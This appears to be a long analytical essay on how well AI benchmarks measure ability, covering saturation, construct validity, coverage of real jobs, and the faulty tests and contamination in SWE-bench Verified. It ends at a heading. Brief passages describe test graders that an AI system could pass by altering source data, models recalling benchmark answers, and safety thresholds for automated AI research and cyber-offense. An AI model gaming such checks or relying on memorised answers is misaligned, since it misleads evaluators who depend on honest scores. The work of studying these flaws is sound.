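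These results are good evidence that AI can handle novelty within a small, closed world. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life, and does not consider Astra a general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects many failures on open-ended tasks. ARC Prize's fourth version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can create new ideas.

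### Tests built from failures

In adversarial selection, which Finnveden noticed in 2020, designers keep the test items that current AI systems fail. This prevents a benchmark from being saturated on release but makes its scores harder to interpret.

Suppose a model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions on a subject, and the designers of a new test keep only the 100 it got wrong. It scores 0% on the new test, although it can answer 90% of the questions on the subject. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 are questions the model gets right half the time. If it takes the new test again, it will score about 25% without having improved. Adversarial selection can therefore make AI look weaker than it is and make it seem to improve faster than it does.

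The remaining failures may also be unimportant quirks. Burnham says that designers of older benchmarks often picked something more or less at random that AI could not do, so later success was weak evidence of other abilities. His recent example of a quirk that people can turn into a test is counting the r's in "strawberry". Whether a system can count letters is weak evidence of whether it can manage a project.

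ARC-AGI has a better rationale than the strawberry question, because learning unfamiliar rules is useful in almost any job. But ARC Prize introduces harder versions as AI improves, which partly explains low scores on the newest one. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited AI's weakness on ARC-AGI-2, which has since almost disappeared.

Designers can also select questions that most people fail, as in GPQA. This favours rare knowledge, where language models have their greatest advantage over most people. A high score can therefore make AI look closer to human ability than it is.

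Moravec's paradox may also partly reflect which examples people notice. A computer that beats a chess champion but cannot fold a towel attracts attention, while tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, rarely do. The examples show that some tasks are hard for people and easy for machines, or the reverse, but not how common such tasks are.

A failure is stronger evidence of a real limitation when the task matters in itself, or when the same weakness appears in tests that different people designed for different purposes. The weakness in the furniture results has appeared in other such tests, and the task itself may matter too, since Epoch AI thinks the skill plausibly matters for more important tasks. The results are therefore better evidence than failure on a trick question, but they concern vision and provide little evidence about judgement or planning.

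### Whether there is a single scale of difficulty

People and AI do not share a single scale of difficulty. In spring 2026, rebuilding gotree was much harder for people than reading a furniture manual, but leading models did the first almost perfectly and failed most of the second. AI does not have a stable scale of its own either. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% within months, and the same model could gain or lose 30 points or more depending on the software around it.

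If "hardest" means the work that takes people longest or that the fewest people can do, premise 2 is too broad. Rebuilding a large program takes weeks, and proving a famous conjecture is beyond almost everyone. Yet both have a precise goal and a result that others can check, as benchmark tasks do.

Choosing a research question or advising a client with conflicting records combines vague goals or missing context with slow, expensive feedback. The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that few benchmark tasks do the same. But these are differences of degree. FrontierCode already includes some unstated requirements in a graded test, and designers could add more. To show that such features put a task out of AI's reach, critics would need to compare tasks that require similar knowledge and take people about the same time, and find that AI does worse as the goals become vaguer, the context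 more limited and the results harder to check.

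## Why benchmarks leave out much expert work

Benchmarks consist mostly of short, self-contained tasks that are easy to grade (premise 1), partly by design. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), grand claims about solving general intelligence dominated early AI. DARPA had the authority and money to move researchers on to concrete problems. It promoted the Common Task Framework, which gave everyone the same split between training and test data. Researchers could then compare methods directly, but only on problems that fitted this format.

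### What makes a task testable

Benchmark designers usually want tasks that are cheap to grade, give the same result when repeated, test all systems the same way, and have a solution the expert writing them already knows. Each requirement rules out some kinds of work.

Designers who want cheap grading have to leave out tasks whose results an expert must read. If a benchmark has 200 tasks and two experts each spend an hour on every answer at $100 an hour, grading one system costs $40,000, and the designers have to pay again for every new model. A program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key costs almost nothing to run. Only 13% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used human ratings, and under 2% relied on them alone.

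AI graders are cheaper, and 17% of the benchmarks used them. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt doubts that they can replace people. AI graders are biased in their own favour, and correcting the bias requires some human grades for comparison. When the model being tested is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human grades needed, so a designer who would otherwise need 1,000 still needs at least 500.

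Benchmark tasks need to be repeatable, which rules out work whose outcome depends on how particular people react, such as a negotiation. Designers can use simulated people instead, but the simulation affects the score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an experiment with retail customer-service tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

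Repeatability also requires graders to agree, and raw agreement can be misleading. If two graders each pass 90% of the work at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this with the formula (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders agreed on 85% of the work, kappa would be only 0.17, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Caban examined 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. He picked the papers to cover the main ways such tests fail, so the proportion may differ across the field.

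To treat all systems alike, designers have to give them the same materials, so they must collect everything the task requires in advance. This removes much of the difficulty of working with missing context. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of evaluating a grant. Working from a prepared dossier is a different job from searching a whole archive, because whoever prepared the dossier has already chosen the evidence. Confidential work is also hard to include, because outsiders cannot run a test on documents that a company will not release.

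Finally, the expert who writes a question must supply a correct answer. This rules out most unsolved problems, and also questions such as which of two research programmes will turn out better. It favours short tasks too, since few experts can spend months producing a model solution.

### Relaxing the classic recipe

In an essay for Epoch AI, Burnham declares the usual format for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. These benchmarks have used text-only tasks that have easily graded answers, take an expert at most several hours, and are still done better by experts than by AI. Burnham recommends giving up at least one of these four features.

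The easiest change is to drop the text-only format, as the furniture test does. Burnham thinks one person can still make an interesting benchmark in a week if it includes images.

Longer tasks are another option. Some existing tests fill a model's input with data and check whether the model can keep track of it all. These may not stay useful for long, since Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of them, GraphWalks, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Burnham sees more potential in long runs of card games such as Magic: The Gathering, because people get good at a game by playing it repeatedly and there is little evidence on whether AI can do the same. He also suggests very large programming jobs, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones in common use.

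Designers can also set tasks that no expert has managed to do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. On optimisation problems, an AI system can keep improving after it beats the best human result. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs.

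Benchmarks can add images, longer tasks or superhuman targets and still be graded automatically. They can therefore still leave out tasks that rely heavily on judgement, which have no agreed automatic check and need experts to decide whether the result is good. One of Burnham's colleagues tested AI on such tasks informally by asking it to do parts of his own job, such as analysing a dataset and writing an article worth publishing.

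To evaluate AI on expert work more regularly, Epoch AI's essay proposes using institutions where people already judge each other's work. An AI system could try to publish a law review article, or to win a short-story contest or a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference. The judges would apply standards their profession had already worked out, as they did at the mathematical olympiad. This would work well for professions that produce written work, but would help less with tasks such as running a department, which no contest or journal judges.

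All these changes take more time and money. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is also expensive, but that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do that than of how to create meaningful new tests.

### How much work benchmarks cover

Two research teams have measured which jobs AI benchmarks represent. Both used O*NET, a US government database that divides occupations into tasks. It lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting contracts, estimating how a case will turn out and supervising legal assistants.

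In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of these tasks to O*NET's occupations and skills, and compared the results with employment figures. When they checked 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

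Computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, dominated the benchmarks, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. The benchmarks included little other work, even work that people do on a computer. The team classed 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management.

Wang and colleagues conclude that designers choose tasks for convenience, favouring those whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to check. The data fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if AI researchers preferred to test the work they know best. As the team acknowledges, there is also a good reason to concentrate on programming, since software can speed up many other kinds of work.

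Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* is more detailed. Mercor supplies AI developers with experts from hundreds of professions and runs its own APEX benchmarks, so it stands to gain if developers decide they need more tests.

Mercor chose 29 benchmarks in which an agent has to do realistic work instead of answering questions. It left out saturated benchmarks and any from other organizations with fewer than 25 public tasks. A language model then matched each benchmark item to every O*NET task it resembled. An O*NET task counts as covered if at least five items match it. Mercor compared the model's choices with those of human experts, but only on the APEX benchmarks.

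By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have even one covered task. Those 208 average between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, although this figure relies on a language model's estimates of the time people spend on each task.

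The table combines results from both studies for three kinds of work that people do mostly on computers.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital (Wang and colleagues) | Share of benchmark examples (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations with a covered task (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

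Legal work appears poorly covered in one study and well covered in the other because one counts benchmark examples and the other counts occupations with at least one covered task. A few dozen legal test items could be a tiny share of all benchmark examples and still give most legal occupations one covered task. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family so that programming would not crowd out other fields.

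Mercor calls its results provisional and says they understate coverage because its list omits many benchmarks. Leaving out saturated tests also lowers measured coverage, particularly of tasks that are easy for AI. The total of 18,797 tasks also includes physical work, which tests for software agents could never cover. Wang's team counted 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve using a computer. If all 924 covered tasks are among them, coverage of computer work is roughly 16%.

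However, O*NET itself is incomplete. In *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and identified 79 tasks that have no counterpart in the database. Benchmarks may therefore cover a smaller share of real work than of the work O*NET lists.

Difficulty of grading is probably not the only reason for the gaps. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks in occupations with large total wage bills. They cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI could affect, but hardly any of the tasks of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work AI could affect to a similar degree. A secretary's filing is presumably no harder to grade than a lawyer's advice, so the likelier explanation is that designers favor occupations that account for more wages.

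Both studies support premise 1 by showing that benchmarks sample a narrow part of human work. But much of the work that benchmarks omit is routine, and AI may already do some of it well. Nobody has measured AI's ability on most tasks, so low coverage doesn't show that its ability is low.

### Construct validity

A test does not have to include every task to be informative, since a good sample can represent a larger set. Whether a benchmark does so is a question of construct validity, for which researchers look for several kinds of evidence:

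- Content validity: the tasks represent all the important parts of the ability. A test of tool use that counts only whether commands run successfully leaves out choosing the right tool.
- Criterion validity: the scores agree with an outside measure of the ability, or predict it. A programming benchmark has this if models with higher scores also write more changes that software maintainers accept.
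- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in a similar order.
- Discriminant validity: the scores agree less with tests of different abilities. A test of social bias should not mainly reflect how well a model reasons.

A high score on GPQA means that a model answers multiple-choice questions in three sciences as well as people with PhDs in them. People often call this "PhD-level science", which is a fair description of the questions but too broad for what the model can do. None of the questions requires original research, so GPQA has poor content validity as a test of PhD-level ability. To establish criterion validity, someone would have to show that models with higher GPQA scores contribute more to real research.

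Benchmarks across a whole field can have very poor content validity. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model abilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Bean and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in individual benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword searches and an AI filter reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

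Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Around 12% used only readily accessible datasets, and another 27% used them in part, while 17% used random sampling.

Convenient material can distort what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions often appear in AI benchmarks. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

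Of the papers, 53% gave evidence of construct validity, but that evidence was sometimes weak. For example, the reviewers accepted as evidence a statement that a new design captured users' intentions better. Only 31% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement after correcting for chance averaged 0.52, which is moderate. The review also ends in 2024, before most current tests built from professional work appeared, so realistic tasks are probably more common now.

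A realistic task can still produce a misleading score, because the grader may check only part of the result. Hua and colleagues examined the 25 public tasks in one section of APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark from Mercor. One task requires a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place. None compares the file with the original list, so a script that uploaded invented users would pass.

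In 13 of the 25 tasks, a system could alter the source data and still pass every test, though this does not show how often AI systems do so. The flaw is easy to fix. In the upload task, one additional check caught all three faulty scripts that the team had written to demonstrate the problem. Until the tests include such checks, passing them is weak evidence that the work is usable.

### Whether 56 benchmarks measure what their names suggest

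Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, then checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly.

They used Spearman's correlation to compare two rankings. For *n* models without ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

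The safety benchmarks often lacked convergent validity, meaning that rankings on tests of the same concept were only weakly correlated. This may be because designers meant different things by the same word. A model that looks safe on one of these tests may therefore look unsafe on another.

On the capability benchmarks, model rankings on a reasoning test often agreed as closely with rankings on tests of other capabilities as with those on other reasoning tests. This may be because a single general ability affects all the scores. The choice of models could also explain it. Those with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and if large models beat small ones at almost everything, all the rankings will be similar. In either case, a high score on a test labelled "reasoning" is not good evidence of a specific strength in reasoning.

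Benchmarks with the same design, such as the same way of scoring answers, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

Desai and colleagues also found individual benchmarks that seem mislabeled. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. When companies release a new commercial model, BBQ is often the only bias test they publish results for. A company could therefore report that its model had become less biased when it had mainly become better at reasoning.

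To keep testing practical, the study's team left out benchmarks that require human graders or more than one exchange with the model. The results therefore cover only the easily graded tests that critics already consider too narrow, and provide no evidence about agents doing long projects.

### How far a score generalises

Benchmarks with the broadest labels attract the strongest criticism. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to AI researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general AI. They argue that these benchmarks lack construct validity as measures of general progress.

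Sampling theory gives one reason to agree. A sample can represent a larger set only if someone can say what the set contains, and nobody has a list of all the tasks that intelligence is useful for. O*NET is an attempt to list the tasks in paid work in the United States, but interviews in just six occupations revealed dozens of omissions.

Defenders of GPQA as a test of answering science questions can fairly say that a score is good evidence about similar tasks, and that readers are at fault if they infer too much from it. But Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, holds that a good benchmark should address more than whether AI can do one specific task. If so, its designers also need evidence for the broader conclusion.

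Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems suggests a more modest use for benchmarks: comparing systems without attaching much meaning to the scores. In image recognition, the ranking of models carried over from one dataset to another, but their accuracy did not, even when the datasets were similar. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

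Hardt does not think this stability extends to today's language-model benchmarks. One reason is that developers train on different data, so a worse model can rank above a better one if its training included more material resembling the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it.

Another reason is that many benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of the best models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model X comes first on tasks 1 and 2 and second on task 3, for a total of 4. Model Y comes second on tasks 1 and 2 and first on task 3, for a total of 5. Then two weak models join. They come last on tasks 1 and 2 but finish between Y and X on task 3. X drops to fourth on that task, which raises its total to 6, so Y takes the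 lead with 5 even though neither X nor Y has changed.

Recent results from Mercor are consistent with Hardt's caution. The company extended GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and published scores for five models on both versions.

| Model | Original score | Extended score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
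| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models' scores fell, by 13 to 27 points, and Fable 5 went from last place to first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.2, so the original ranking did not predict the new one. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since four of them scored within 1.5 points of each other on the original test. Contamination, harder tasks or stricter grading could explain the lower scores.

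## What a saturated benchmark can and cannot show

The close scores on the original GDPval are one sign of saturation but do not establish it on their own. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but far below the ceiling, they call it stagnated. Five models that all score about 30% have not solved the task, and a new training method may separate them again.

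This definition does not depend on human performance. GPQA Diamond still distinguished new models for about a year after o1 beat one of its expert baselines.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and Reuel's team turned the definition into an index. For each benchmark, they took the scores of the five best models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the first- and fifth-place scores as fractions, the standard error of the gap is √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/*m*), where *m* would normally be the number of questions, *n*. The team used √*n* instead because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise appear to have almost no uncertainty. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *R*, and the index is exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when first and fifth place are tied and falls towards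 0 as the gap grows. The team calls saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

SWE-bench Verified, the vetted version of SWE-bench, has 500 programming problems. The system card (a report on abilities and risks) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 lists five models' scores on it, from 80.9% down to 76.2%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 4.7 percentage points. With *m* = √500, or about 22, the standard error of that gap is 12 points, so *R* is 0.38 and the index is 0.86, which counts as high.

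The team applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI developers' reports and widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high.

That share is uncertain. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high even when every model does badly, and some of the 29 may have stagnated. The share also depends heavily on the use of √*n*. With *m* = 500 instead, the index for SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.86 to 0.04, which counts as low. When the team made this change for all 60 benchmarks, their order stayed much the same (a Spearman correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

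Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 43% of benchmarks up to two years old and 55% of those over five years old. That difference could be due to chance, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed all the properties together. The other was size, as benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula. For example, the two SWE-bench Verified scores above would give an index of 0.94 on a benchmark with 100 questions and 0.52 on one with 10,000.

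Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI as one that had lasted, although GPT-6.2 has since scored over 95% on its first two versions. Keeping test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private data, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The evidence on answer formats is more informative because the groups were larger. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice, so dropping multiple choice may make a test more realistic but does not seem to make it last longer.

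### Why scores flatten near the ceiling

A simple model from educational testing explains why a benchmark stops separating good systems. It gives each system an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty, both on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities uses a similar curve. The table gives expected scores on two 100-item tests, one with every item at difficulty 0 and the other with every item at difficulty 5.

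| Ability | Score on items of difficulty 0 | Score on items of difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 73.1% |

On the easier test, raising ability from 0 to 2 adds 38 points to the score. An equal increase from 4 to 6 adds only 1.6 points. The standard error of a score of 98.2% on 100 items is 1.3 points, so a single run could easily miss that improvement or show one that did not happen. On the harder test, raising ability from 4 to 6 adds 46 points.

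A flattening curve is therefore poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. On the harder test, the score barely changes as ability rises from 0 to 2, then climbs steeply. Sudden jumps after years of near-zero results, as on ARC-AGI-1, can come from steady improvement, but they can also come from a change in method.

### Wrong answer keys and SWE-bench Verified

Faulty items lower the maximum score below 100%. If a fraction *e* of the items reject every correct answer, the expected score is (1 − *e*) times the value in the table. With 10% faulty items, raising ability from 4 to 6 on the easier test lifts the score from 88.4% to 89.8%. Someone who did not know about the faults might mistake the missing 10% for problems that are still too hard for AI.

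SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Each problem consists of a real bug report and the project's code from before the repair. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original, keeping 500 of 1,699 problems after three software engineers had reviewed each one. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were the cause.

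OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of fixing the bug. In one problem, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for things the problem description didn't ask for. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

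The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them by ordinary means, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score so far. This is a rough estimate, because some of the faulty problems may be extremely hard rather than impossible, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. But it still means that slow progress on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence for the rate claim, that AI is not improving at hard tasks.

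The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reveal about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

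Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects do not simply cancel out. A model that remembers the original fix can meet a requirement that a better programmer who had never seen the fix could not know about. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI had some competitive interest in the change, since Anthropic's best model led GPT-5.2 by about a point at the time, but it published examples that outsiders can check. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

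### A lower bound without an upper bound

Suppose a system answers all 100 items of difficulty 0 correctly. A system with an ability of 3.5 would do this only about 5% of the time, so the perfect score is good evidence that the system's ability is at least 3.5. The score doesn't set an upper limit, because a system with an ability of 6 would get a perfect score 78% of the time, and one with an ability of 10 almost always would.

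A high score thus gives a lower bound on ability at similar tasks, if the system had not memorized the answers and the grader checked everything that matters. It does not show the upper limit of that ability or how the system would do on different kinds of tasks. A saturated benchmark therefore cannot show whether AI is close to general intelligence or far from it.

Low scores can instead set an upper bound on a system's ability. If a system fails every item, its ability is probably well below the items' difficulty, but this bound holds only if the testers obtained the system's best performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's first results on ARC-AGI-3 were a poor upper bound, because two settings changes raised its score sharply.

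### Safety decisions that need an upper bound

Someone deciding whether to use AI for a job mainly wants a lower bound on the system's ability, some assurance that it can do the work. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release often needs an upper bound, to show that it can't do something dangerous.

A rule-out test can give an upper bound on a model's abilities by using tasks that any system with a particular dangerous ability could do. A properly tested model that fails these tasks does not have the ability. Rule-out tests stop being useful once models pass them, because the tasks are easier than the dangerous activity itself and a model that passes may still lack the ability.

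In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on Anthropic's tests for them to confidently rule out one of the company's danger levels. A model reaches this level, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's safety measures would not keep pace. The tests were self-contained research and programming tasks. In one, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental software around it and a 190-fold speedup with the standard software. On a separate set of research tasks, it scored 0.612, just above the 0.6 limit for confidently ruling out the danger level.

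The model did not pass every test. Its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the complex tests, below the 90% threshold. On 45 of the longer problems from SWE-bench Verified, it solved an average of 21.2, just short of the 22.5 required for a lower danger level. Flawed tests may have caused some of those failures, given what OpenAI found in the same benchmark that month. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the higher level.

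Anthropic instead based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, within three months and with better software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final count as 0 of 16. Even so, it described the model as in a "gray zone" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

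METR, the research group that measures time horizons, reviewed a later Anthropic risk report that relied on the same survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that the survey cannot support a conclusion of very low risk. The most pessimistic option was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance. The survey's title, its wording, and the decision to follow up only with people whose answers implied more risk may all have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly given a revised answer, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one unclear.

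METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it was automating a whole field of research. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though METR says it made no redactions.

Besides the survey, Anthropic looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6 and found many real research tasks that the model had failed to complete but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures give a better upper bound on the model's ability than a vote does, because they involve the actual job. Staff also said that the model had trouble managing week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity and weighing the organisation's priorities. These problems involve vague goals and missing context, which premise 2 relies on. The evidence comes from one company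 and an older model, so it supports the level claim for early 2026 but doesn't show how long the weaknesses will last.

Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests and that the company could no longer use them to track progress. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This reverses the burden of proof, because the developer acts when it cannot put an upper bound on a model's abilities, without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic had done something similar with Opus 4.6 by preparing the kind of risk report that its policy required only for models above the threshold.

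Harder tests can again show the upper limit of what models can do, but perhaps not for long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

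Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network under these conditions. They do not show how well the model would do against a better-defended network. The conditions also favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is a lower bound on the models' underlying ability, but a real attack on a defended company could be harder.

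### Whether saturated tests are still useful

Burnham argued on Epoch AI's podcast that saturation is not a problem in itself. He thinks even a benchmark that AI solves completely on release day is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. He added that careful work can make a benchmark last, and estimated that GPQA took two years to saturate even though it predates today's reasoning models. His colleague Adamczewski accepts that benchmarks now cover less of what people want to know about AI, but expects demand for them to continue because people need some way to compare new models.

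The item model supports part of this reply. A test that no longer separates the best systems can still separate weaker ones, which matters to someone choosing a small, cheap model. The date of saturation also shows forecasters when AI reached a known level. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that if a test is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, saturation may mean that AI has mastered that skill. However, none of this provides the upper bound needed for a safety decision.

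A saturated test can regain some of its value if researchers also measure time and cost, which can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time they finished, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These measures show how efficiently a system does a task it can already do, but not whether it can do a harder one.

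Another approach is to keep adding harder items. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, hidden subsets of questions that change over time, and rules set in advance for revising or retiring a benchmark. New items make scores from different years hard to compare, unless some systems take both the old and new versions. In the item model, those shared results place both sets of items on one scale. Without them, harder questions alone could explain a fall from 95% to 40%.

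Building new tests takes time, and AI may be able to solve them before they are ready. Burnham suggests releasing a small sample of difficult tasks first and abandoning the project if AI solves them. Adamczewski thinks AI can speed up the work and guesses it made him about twice as fast, though he admits that people are bad at judging this.

Adamczewski's preferred solution is a type of task whose difficulty designers can raise almost without limit, and he built MirrorCode on this principle. The same instructions can apply to a program of ten lines or, in principle, to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. The unsolved problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* also have no known human ceiling. Burnham says the main obstacle there is finding interesting problems whose solutions a program can check.

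Both designs keep an exact goal, so they do not test for the weaknesses that Anthropic's staff saw. Failure to rebuild the Linux kernel would set an upper bound on how much precisely specified programming AI could do.

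## How AI came to prove new theorems

For years, proving a new theorem was a standard example of hard human work that scaling had not enabled AI to do. AI systems now prove new theorems, so mathematics is the best available test of whether progress on benchmark tasks carries over to the hardest human work (premise 3). It is also a field where researchers pessimistic about AI have given precise numerical estimates.

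### The MATH extrapolation

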